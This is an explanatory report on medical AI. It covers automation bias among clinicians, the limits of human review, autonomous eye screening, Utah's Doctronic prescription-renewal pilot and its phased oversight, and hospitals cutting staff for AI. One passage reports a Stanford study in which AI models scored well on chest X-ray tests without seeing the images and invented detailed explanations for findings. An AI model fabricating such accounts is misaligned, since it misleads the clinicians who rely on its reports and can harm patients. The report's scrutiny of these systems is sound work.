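| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
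|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The confidence intervals don't rule out a modest loss of skill. The odds of finding a polyp could have been up to 24% lower for experienced doctors and 21% lower for the others. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

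The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The tool had not helped the experienced doctors to begin with, so they may have had little reason to depend on it. The two studies also counted different things.

Deskilling is therefore plausible but unproven, at least over the short periods these studies covered. They offer little evidence about how a doctor would be affected by letting an LLM suggest her diagnoses for ten years. Clinicians can also learn from a tool, and in Penda's Kenyan clinics their first entries triggered fewer red alerts as the months passed.

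### The clinician as failsafe

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop*, an essay published by *The BMJ* in May 2026, that a clinician's review cannot serve as a failsafe for patients. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable.

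So even where doctors can override the AI without approval, a doctor who is right to disagree with it has to spend extra time, while agreeing takes little.

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say this rests on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can both care for patients and reliably find errors in complex systems. They argue that by relying on this assumption, regulators and developers shift responsibility for AI safety from the companies that build the systems to the doctors who use them.

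The experiments support the claim that review is unreliable. The physicians who used CORA stopped a third of errors, which is too few to call their review a failsafe. Clinicians also can't see some failures, because they meet patients one at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis model before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false, Sánchez reports. A nurse might suspect that many of the alerts are wrong, but she has no way to count the patients for whom no alert came, whereas the developer or the hospital can.

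None of this shows that patients would be safer without review. Catching a third of the errors is better than catching none, as long as the reviewer doesn't change too many right answers to wrong ones. The more practical lesson from the essay is that developers and hospitals should have to show that a tool is safe enough with the reviewers it will actually have, assuming those reviewers will miss many of its errors.

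### What might help

Clinicians who write down their own view before seeing the AI's have something to compare its advice with. The physicians in the dermatology study did this for every question, but still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 14 of the 43 doctors who went first asked the AI nothing beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed answers after seeing its analysis. The trial planted no errors, so it can't show how well going first protects against bad advice. Going first should work better against findings the AI misses, because a radiologist who has already searched the whole image can't have relied on the absence of a mark, but none of these trials tested this.

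Better evidence supports showing clinicians how uncertain the advice is. Dratsch proposed something similar after his mammography study, according to Medical Xpress (2023). In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light produced by three LLMs from other families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

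This result may overstate how well the traffic light works. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the other three LLMs had no reason to make the same ones. Zöller and colleagues found that LLMs tend to agree with one another on wrong answers, so in ordinary use the light could be green when the advice is wrong. A doctor might then trust the light for the same reason physicians trusted CORA's citations.

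Explanations look less promising. According to Bokov and colleagues, Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. An explanation helps only if it looks less convincing when the AI is wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest trying systems that indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

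Hospitals could also plant errors themselves, as the researchers did. They would add a few known mistakes to a reviewer's queue, count how many she caught, and make sure that none reached a patient. At the error rate in the lung pathology trial, a reviewer meets a real mistake about once in 43 cases, and the hospital may never learn which ones she missed. With planted mistakes, the hospital could measure her detection rate much sooner. Knowing about them might also keep reviewers alert, though no trial has yet tested this. But reviewers who expect planted mistakes may start to overrule good advice. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with the AI and auditing how they perform without it, but says that both measures still need validation.

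Regular practice without the tool would provide such an audit and might preserve skill. The evidence for deskilling is too mixed to show how much practice doctors need, and practising on patients without the tool could harm them. In one colonoscopy trial that Sánchez cites, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. Where a tool helps that much, it would be better for doctors to practise on recorded procedures.

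There is surprisingly little evidence for protected review time, which seems the most obvious remedy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology images, found that AI advice caused clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure may have made the resulting errors more severe. It did not make the bias more frequent, but there were probably too few cases to detect such an effect. Time is also not enough by itself, since the physicians in Qazi's trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice.

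Reviewers need time to do more than click "reject". In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed patients' cases to AI systems in stages and stepped in at the first error. Telling the system only to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason fixed 73.6%. However, the systems made new and potentially unsafe decisions after 30.2% of these detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the instructions to reconsider. A doctor who supervises such a system has to explain what was wrong and keep checking its later decisions, and staff cuts would leave her less time for both.

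## Where has AI been allowed to make medical decisions, and on what conditions?

American regulators have let software make decisions alone in a few narrow tasks. The most established is testing for diabetic eye disease. The most disputed is renewing prescriptions in Utah, where doctors were still approving every renewal nine months after the state announced the pilot.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

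Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong. Many people with diabetes skip the regular eye examinations that would reveal the damage. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software gives one of two results. Either it has found more than mild disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it has not and the patient should come back in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. It doesn't choose a treatment or look for other eye diseases, and clinics aren't supposed to use it on people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision.

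In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. For comparison, experts who did not know the software's results graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device, so the preset minimums and blinded graders are important safeguards against bias.

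Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At those rates the software would refer 87 of them, along with about 84 people who don't have it. The other 13 patients with the disease would be told to come back in a year. A false alarm leads to an eye examination the patient didn't need. Patients whose disease is missed usually have another chance to be diagnosed at the next test, though a fast-moving case could do lasting damage before then.

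Wolf and colleagues (2024) later tested whether the software gets more people examined. They randomised 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21, younger than the adults for whom the FDA had authorised the device. Everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months, so the alternative to the AI test was mostly no examination. Someone still had to act on the software's decision, and only 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal result went on to see a specialist.

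The manufacturer carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's errors when clinics use it as directed. This gives the company a reason to keep the software from being used on patients it can't assess well. The American Medical Association wants developers to bear the liability for autonomous AI.

### The agreement in Utah

Renewing a prescription gives the patient a drug, so mistakes can do harm more directly than in eye screening. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI products. One of those companies, Doctronic, runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39.

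The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms on which Doctronic's software can renew prescriptions. Although it is titled a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025. A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks this against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in the patient's health. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

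Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions in Utah, must pass a case to a doctor if the records conflict or the case is complicated. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a critical article in *JAMA Health Forum*. These include antidepressants, birth control, blood pressure pills and blood thinners. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

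Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software issues renewals itself and doctors review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state's licensing division promised not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It also promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against a doctor just for being the named prescriber on a prescription renewed by the AI, provided the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. So in the later phases a renewal could carry the name of a doctor who had never looked at it, though patients keep their right to sue.

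The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls Doctronic the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills". In the same release, the senator who sponsored the law promises that automation "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment". The senator's description fits the first phase of the pilot, in which the software advises and a human is in the loop, but the other two phases fit the description of Doctronic as a prescriber.

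### What Doctronic had to show first

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence came from a study of 500 urgent care consultations over video or chat. Its software chose the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of them and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The study also tested a different task from the pilot, since diagnosing a new complaint has little to do with noticing that a drug someone has taken for years no longer suits them.

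The agreement lists measures for each phase of the pilot, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often a renewal reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault, but it sets no score that the software must reach. For the third phase, it adds patient satisfaction and speed. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who has a bleed three weeks after a renewal may never tell the company.

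In the eye test trial, the researchers set a standard they could have failed to meet, but it is hard to say what result would count as failure in Utah. The state can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason, which protects patients if officials are alert and willing to act, but leaves the decision to their judgement.

### The first five months

The state published results in May, and news reports have quoted two figures for how often doctors agreed with the AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives 91%, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives both 91% and 97%.

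The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found 97% of the recommendations appropriate, so the 91% and 97% figures are both correct. The table scales the percentages up to 1,000 requests, but the real sample was small.

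| What happened | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was appropriate | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is biased in the software's favour because second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. Their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the 655 approvals and questioned 5% of them, for example, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations. The 91% figure is better, although a doctor who wants a laboratory result hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

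The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the patient hadn't mentioned and the AI hadn't asked about. Automation bias may have raised agreement further. The state has since started an independent review. It would be most useful if its reviewers had each patient's full medical record and didn't know what the AI had recommended.

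The AI referred 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31% of those referrals were unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. According to TechTarget, state officials wrote in their data sheet that they "aren't rushing to see that happen". Their caution seems right, because any change that makes the software approve more of the 87 cases referred unnecessarily will probably also make it approve some of the 193 that needed a doctor.

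About three months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. In October 2026, doctors still had to approve every prescription renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

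So Utah has not yet tested autonomous renewal. It has tested an adviser, under closer supervision than most advisers get.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need to change, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the treatment may have stopped working. A patient who keeps renewing without an assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years. The American College of Physicians objected on similar grounds to any renewal that a doctor doesn't review at the time, and the consumer group Public Citizen backed the call for suspension.

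The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The doctor's review in the first phase answers the call for immediate suspension fairly well, but the response doesn't answer the objection to the second and third phases, which are the pilot's purpose.

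Two weeks later, the state addressed one of the critics' main complaints, that Doctronic doesn't need to see a patient's medical record. In a memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected but little about the patient's health. It may not show a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision last month to stop the drug. The office also conceded that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

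The office still decided not to require the record. Its best argument is that doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refills without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Requiring records would also exclude patients without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate and may have the most to gain. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask those who decline why.

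The memorandum's other argument is weaker. The office reasoned that records would add little safety because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But a few pages later it proposed requiring current laboratory results on file before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test for patients on the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. All these drugs had been on the list from the start, so the original selection was less careful than the office assumed.

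HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state later dropped two drugs and that its AI office set up a joint working group with the board. The board thus improved the pilot without stopping it. If doctors and pharmacists had raised these problems before launch, they could have spared some patients the risk.

*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that doctors sometimes let a prescription run out so that the patient has to come in, and then check on other health problems. No agreement rate can measure this use of renewals. Utah's agreement limits how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician, which should preserve some of these visits.

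### How many patients are enough?

Even a perfect record in the first phase would prove little about rare harms. If software makes *n* decisions without a serious error, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record is about 3/*n*. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors is

(1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ ≈ 0.05.

If 250 decisions contained no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. With 1,250 error-free decisions, one for each patient in the first two phases, it could be as high as 0.24%, or about one in 400. Showing that serious errors happen less than once in 10,000 renewals would take about 30,000 decisions without one.

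This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error and that later patients resemble the early ones. Both assumptions favour the software. Patients who are comfortable uploading a photograph of a pill bottle may be younger and healthier than those who join later.

The pilot may still be worth running at this size. A one-in-400 rate of serious errors might be an improvement on rushed human renewals, whose error rate nobody in this dispute seems to have measured. But most of the evidence on rare harms would have to come from the third phase, when doctors would review no more than a tenth of renewals. It would be better to track hospital visits and treatment changes for every patient in that phase, and compare them with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic.

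Low fees make it hard to sustain frequent review by doctors. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a $4 fee pays for 96 seconds of it, even if the company spends the whole fee on review. If doctors reviewed only 10% of cases, the same fee would pay for up to 16 minutes on each case reviewed.

### Licences for software

Utah's rules come from a contract with one company, and the company proposed the safety protocol in it. Another company could negotiate different rules. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Health Affairs* that AI tools which work like clinicians instead need a common licensing framework that defines when they are ready to practise.

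Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed their own licensing framework in *JAMA* in May 2026. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how much a doctor adds to a good AI system, but a licence appeals to people on both sides of that dispute. It would let AI practise legally, which people who expect it to outperform doctors want, but only after it passed a test that doubters think it might fail.

The model for such a licence is a doctor's licence. Doctors pass examinations and then work under supervision. A state board decides whether to license them and can suspend them if they prove dangerous. Each part of this process would need to change for software.

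Assessment would have to rely mostly on supervised practice and less on examinations, because written cases were a poor predictor of the models' results in Bean's trial. Utah's first phase resembles a short residency in that respect, except that the trainee's employer writes the assessments.

The body that grants the licence would also need people who can assess both software and medicine. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judges whether Doctronic can advance, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists both protecting the public and fostering innovation among the office's objectives. The office says it has no stake in any company's success. Still, it would look better if a separate body decided when a pilot the office had approved could drop its safeguards.

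A licence is also harder to withdraw from an AI system than from a doctor. A doctor changes little from year to year, but a company can replace its model overnight, so a licence would have to cover a particular version and lapse after a major update. Suspending a widely used system could also leave a whole region without prescription renewals at once, and regulators may hesitate to do it unless clinics keep enough staff to take over.

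### Moving up in stages

Most proposals for conditional autonomy start with a doctor checking everything and reduce the checks as evidence comes in. Zabolotnii and colleagues favour this approach, and Utah's three phases follow it. But the evidence from one stage may not show what will happen in the next. If doctors in the first phase corrected 9% of recommendations, the pilot would show how well the AI does with doctors' corrections and how often doctors thought it needed them, but not what happens to patients when those corrections stop.

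*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google design that uses AI earlier in the visit but permanently requires a doctor's approval. A version of the company's AMIE chatbot interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It then drafts a diagnosis and a plan, which a primary care doctor later edits or approves before the patient hears either.

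In a test with 60 scenarios and patient actors, Vedadi and colleagues compared the AI system with two groups of clinicians who interviewed patients under the same restrictions. The AI took better histories and wrote better summaries and plans, and the supervising doctor's final decisions were better when based on the AI's material. Supervision took less time than a full consultation had in earlier research. The researchers warn that clinicians don't normally work under these restrictions, so the test probably underestimates how well clinicians perform.

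This design needs less evidence than autonomous prescribing because a doctor still judges every plan. A clinic could withdraw it if audits showed doctors were approving too many bad plans. But the doctor sees only the AI's account of the patient, so the audits should cover the interviews too.

ARPA-H, the US health department's agency for high-risk research, launched a programme called ADVOCATE this year to fund the development of AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease. One agent would deal with patients and a second AI would supervise it. As a research programme, ADVOCATE can't itself permit any system to treat patients, and ARPA-H intends the developers to seek FDA authorisation. The supervising AI might fail in the same ways as the first agent, so the FDA would need to see how often both miss the same danger.

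### Do pilots widen before the evidence is in?

Critics worry that a pilot lets a company get permission before it has produced the evidence. Stopping a pilot becomes awkward once the company has customers and the state has announced a success. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a system regulators have already accepted and faces less scrutiny the second time.

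Utah's later decisions give this worry some support. On 5 October 2026, with Doctronic still in its first phase, the state announced three more pilots. An app from Nolla Health will write first prescriptions for acne, which goes further than renewing a medicine a doctor has already chosen. August AI will handle refills for people with long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic floor exercises for women with problems such as incontinence. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually run without human review. The state had also approved a chatbot from Legion Health that renews some psychiatric medicines, according to DevStyler.

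Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hoped to add injected drugs, including some for diabetes, after showing that the system is safe. The company has also talked to regulators in Arizona. Oskowitz had already told Politico, as Becker's Hospital Review reports, that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor". No trial has shown anything like this, and a founder who believes it is unlikely to ask for more checks.

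Defenders can reply that the newer pilots differ from the first in more than scope. Nolla's covers eight creams and gels for adults with mild or moderate acne. A mistake with these will usually cause dry or peeling skin, whereas a mistake with a blood thinner can kill. A doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Nolla must report harmful events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, and a physician chosen by the Medical Licensing Board oversees the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval before they can reduce human oversight.

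Those are better terms than Doctronic's original ones, so officials seem to have learned from the first pilot. They also plan to use outside evaluators, and the director of the AI office told KPCW that the state was bringing in more expertise (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). On this view, regulators learn more from several small trials of different tasks than from one trial that they must finish before starting another.

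Delay can harm patients too. Pavelle blames missed medication for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription. Taken at face value, that would be 37,500 deaths, but this figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and a quicker renewal won't help them much. Nobody knows how many of the deaths software could prevent, but the pilot could help estimate the number by measuring whether patients who use Doctronic miss fewer doses. That would be more informative than another agreement rate.

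The reply is strongest when each new permission is small and each pilot advances only after producing its own evidence. Doctronic has waited for that evidence. The state could make it easier to trust that the next company will too by publishing, before a pilot begins, the error rate that would let it advance and the rate that would end it.

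## How do cost pressures lead hospitals to replace staff with AI?

An AI tool can pay for itself if it lets a hospital treat more patients or bill for more. Otherwise the hospital usually has to pay for it by cutting staff, because they account for more than half of a typical US hospital's spending. That leaves fewer people to check what the AI produces.

### What a tool has to save

Suppose a hospital employs ten reviewers at $100,000 a year each and adds an AI tool that costs $200,000 a year. The hospital breaks even only if it cuts two reviewers. Each of the eight remaining reviewers then has to handle 25% more cases, with 20% less time for each case.

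Whether the review gets worse depends on which step is shortened. Suppose a case used to take 30 minutes, with 10 spent collecting the records and 20 judging them, but can now take only 24.

| Minutes per case | Collecting records | Checking the tool's output | Judging the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Tool saves six minutes of collecting | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Tool saves two minutes of collecting | 8 | 0 | 16 |
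| Tool saves six minutes, but its output takes three to check | 4 | 3 | 17 |

Reviewers keep their full 20 minutes only if the tool saves at least six minutes after subtracting the time spent checking its output. Any shortfall reduces the time for human review. The problem in the last row is the most likely one with LLMs, because someone has to check a fluent summary against the chart.

The same calculation applies to a team of any size. A tool that costs 20% of the payroll has to save 20% of the time on each case for the hospital to break even. To save money, the hospital has to cut more staff. Cutting a third post would save it $100,000 a year, but the seven remaining reviewers would each handle 43% more cases and have 30% less time for each one.

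A growing hospital can reduce the time spent reviewing each case without laying anyone off. If its caseload rises by 20%, a hospital with ten reviewers can buy the AI tool instead of hiring two more. The ten reviewers then have 17% less time per case.

A hospital can end up with weaker review even if nobody there wants it. Replacing staff with AI saves salaries in this year's budget, while a missed diagnosis may come to light years later or never, and the patient bears most of the harm.

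### Automation that saves little

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) why employers may automate work even where the gain in productivity is small. In their account, automation reduces the demand for workers by taking over tasks that people used to do, but it also lowers costs, which can let the employer expand and hire people for other tasks.

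An employer will switch to a machine that is only slightly cheaper than the worker. The worker loses just as much as they would to a highly productive machine, but the small saving creates little work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines, including supermarket self-checkouts, "so-so technologies". In the illustration with three posts cut, the reviewers lose $300,000 in pay. The software vendor receives $200,000 of that, and the hospital keeps only $100,000.

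Health care may be especially prone to replacing staff with AI to cut costs, because it is hard to tell whether the AI is doing the same job. Shoppers notice at once when a self-checkout fails, but patients have no way of knowing that someone spent four minutes less thinking about their file. A hospital could therefore gain from a tool that makes care worse overall, as long as most of the harm falls on other people.

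Some vendors have encouraged hospitals to compare the price of AI with staff wages. Hippocratic AI, which sells AI assistants for nursing tasks, advertised them at $9 an hour, against about $40 for a registered nurse, according to The Nevadan's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025). The company later dropped that language and stressed how carefully it had tested the assistants. The hourly comparison was misleading because an assistant that phones patients before a procedure can't do most of what a nurse does.

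### Radiologists in New York

"We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," Mitchell Katz, the doctor who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel in March 2026, if the system was ready to take on the regulatory challenge. As financial background, Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that rising demand for imaging has made radiologists more expensive.

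Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* reports that Katz gave breast screening as an example. AI would read each mammogram first, and a radiologist would look only at those it flagged as abnormal, which he said would bring "major savings". Most mammograms are normal, so for most women the AI's result would take effect without a person approving it. The hospital would save much less if a radiologist still had to examine every normal image properly.

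Katz also sees AI as a way to expand access to screening as well as to cut costs, according to TechSpot. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, told the same panel that AI could make a decisive difference to hospitals with little money, Infobae's *Cáncer de mama* (2026) reports. If a poor hospital would otherwise stop offering mammograms, a mammogram read by AI could easily be better than no mammogram.

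David Lubarsky of Westchester Medical Center told the panel that his hospital's AI outperformed doctors on low-risk negative mammograms and was wrong in only 3 of 10,000. How good that is depends on what the hospital counted as wrong. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening found between 50 and 64 cancers per 10,000 women, so three missed cancers per 10,000 could be about one in twenty of the cancers present. But about 18 cancers per 10,000 surfaced between screening rounds even when two radiologists had read the images. Lubarsky's figure is excellent if it includes such cancers, but if it includes only cases in which a radiologist disagreed with the AI about the same image, it leaves out every cancer that both missed.

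MASAI supports Katz's plan less than it might seem to. Swedish screening normally uses two readers, and AI let the hospitals drop the second for most women, which cut the number of readings by 44%. At least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. American screening normally uses a single reader, so Katz's plan would remove the only radiologist.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that readings by AI alone "would immediately result in patient harm and death", but his prediction is no better supported than the claim he was attacking. The Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's own hospitals, said technology should strengthen professional expertise, not replace it. Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, which Katz used to run, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according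 to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. These critics know the work better than most hospital executives, but they also have jobs and incomes to protect.

Futurism also cites a Stanford study in which AI models scored well on chest X-ray tests without being given the images, and invented detailed explanations for findings on X-rays they had never received. The study is a good reason to distrust general-purpose models that score well on written benchmarks, but it is less relevant to specialised mammography software that researchers have tested in real screening programmes.

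What Katz proposed needs a change in New York's rules, so for now the law protects radiologists' role more than their hospitals' budgets do.

### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

Nurses in *utilization review* at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx read patients' charts and argued to insurers that care was medically necessary. On 28 May 2026, the hospital wrote to all 12 to say it would eliminate their jobs in 45 days. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, says AI software is replacing them. Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading", according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026).

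The software, from Datavant, had arrived a few months earlier. When the nurses returned from a 41-day strike in February, they had to start using it to send patient information to insurers. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, said they thought it was there to clear the strike backlog, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026). Once the number of cases returned to normal, the hospital told them to keep using it.

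The two sides don't agree that Datavant's tool is AI. Datavant's website calls it an AI platform. A Montefiore spokesperson called it a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork but didn't address whether it uses AI, and one nurse recalled management saying it doesn't use AI. Shuler writes in the Bronx Times' *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that’s not good for patients* that two doctors and the software took over the work. Another nurse, Ajita Mathew, had heard that someone would click on the relevant parts of a chart and send them to the insurer, but she didn't know whether a nurse or a machine would do the clicking.

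Whether the software is called AI matters less to patients than whether someone with clinical training still reads the chart and uses it to argue their case. If Mathew's description is right, the insurer now receives a bundle of records instead of a nurse's argument, which would be a loss even if the software contained no AI. But if much of the nurses' time was spent assembling and sending documents, two doctors with good software might manage the remaining judgement calls, and the hospital's description would be fair.

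Montefiore has a financial reason to handle appeals well, since it loses money when an insurer refuses to pay. Software might also let it contest claims too small to justify a nurse's time. Complicated cases are more worrying because they cost the most to argue and are the hardest to automate. Shuler fears that the hospital will drop appeals that the software rates as unpromising. Giving up on an appeal with a one-in-five chance of success can be sensible for the hospital even though the patient may need the operation.

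Shuler asked the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review" and to use AI to support the nurses, according to NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026). That would have made the software an advisory tool. According to Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, the nurses had also just won a contract with safeguards against AI, and the union considers the layoffs a breach of that contract. Other unions are bargaining for similar terms. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in their contract in the autumn, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). Montefiore's example suggests that such clauses need to define what counts as AI.

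### Heart monitors and a helpline

Telemetry technicians watch the heart rhythms of many hospital patients at once and call a nurse when a rhythm looks dangerous. In November 2026, Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio announced that it was phasing them out in favour of technology that sends data directly to caregivers. Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, reports that dozens of technicians will lose their jobs to AI. In its statement, the hospital described an upgrade that will "bring critical information closer to the bedside" and did not mention AI.

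Technicians filter out false alarms as well as passing on real ones. A loose electrode or a patient brushing their teeth can look like a dangerous rhythm on the monitor, and a technician who recognises this spares the nurse a trip. Nurses will hear about real emergencies sooner if the new system filters alarms as well as the technicians did, but if it doesn't, they will have to filter alarms themselves while caring for the same number of patients. The technicians' union said it was meeting administrators to "determine next steps".

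Hospitals outsourced work and laid off staff long before they had language models, so AI is not necessarily the cause of the cuts they make now. Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire is moving its medical records department to an outside company and will eliminate an undisclosed number of jobs in January 2027, according to Valley News' *Dartmouth Health cuts positions in transition to Conifer Health Solutions* (2026). Less than three months earlier, it had laid off 124 people and eliminated 303 open positions. Nothing suggests that AI caused these cuts. A hospital may also find it convenient to present cuts it would have made anyway as modernisation.

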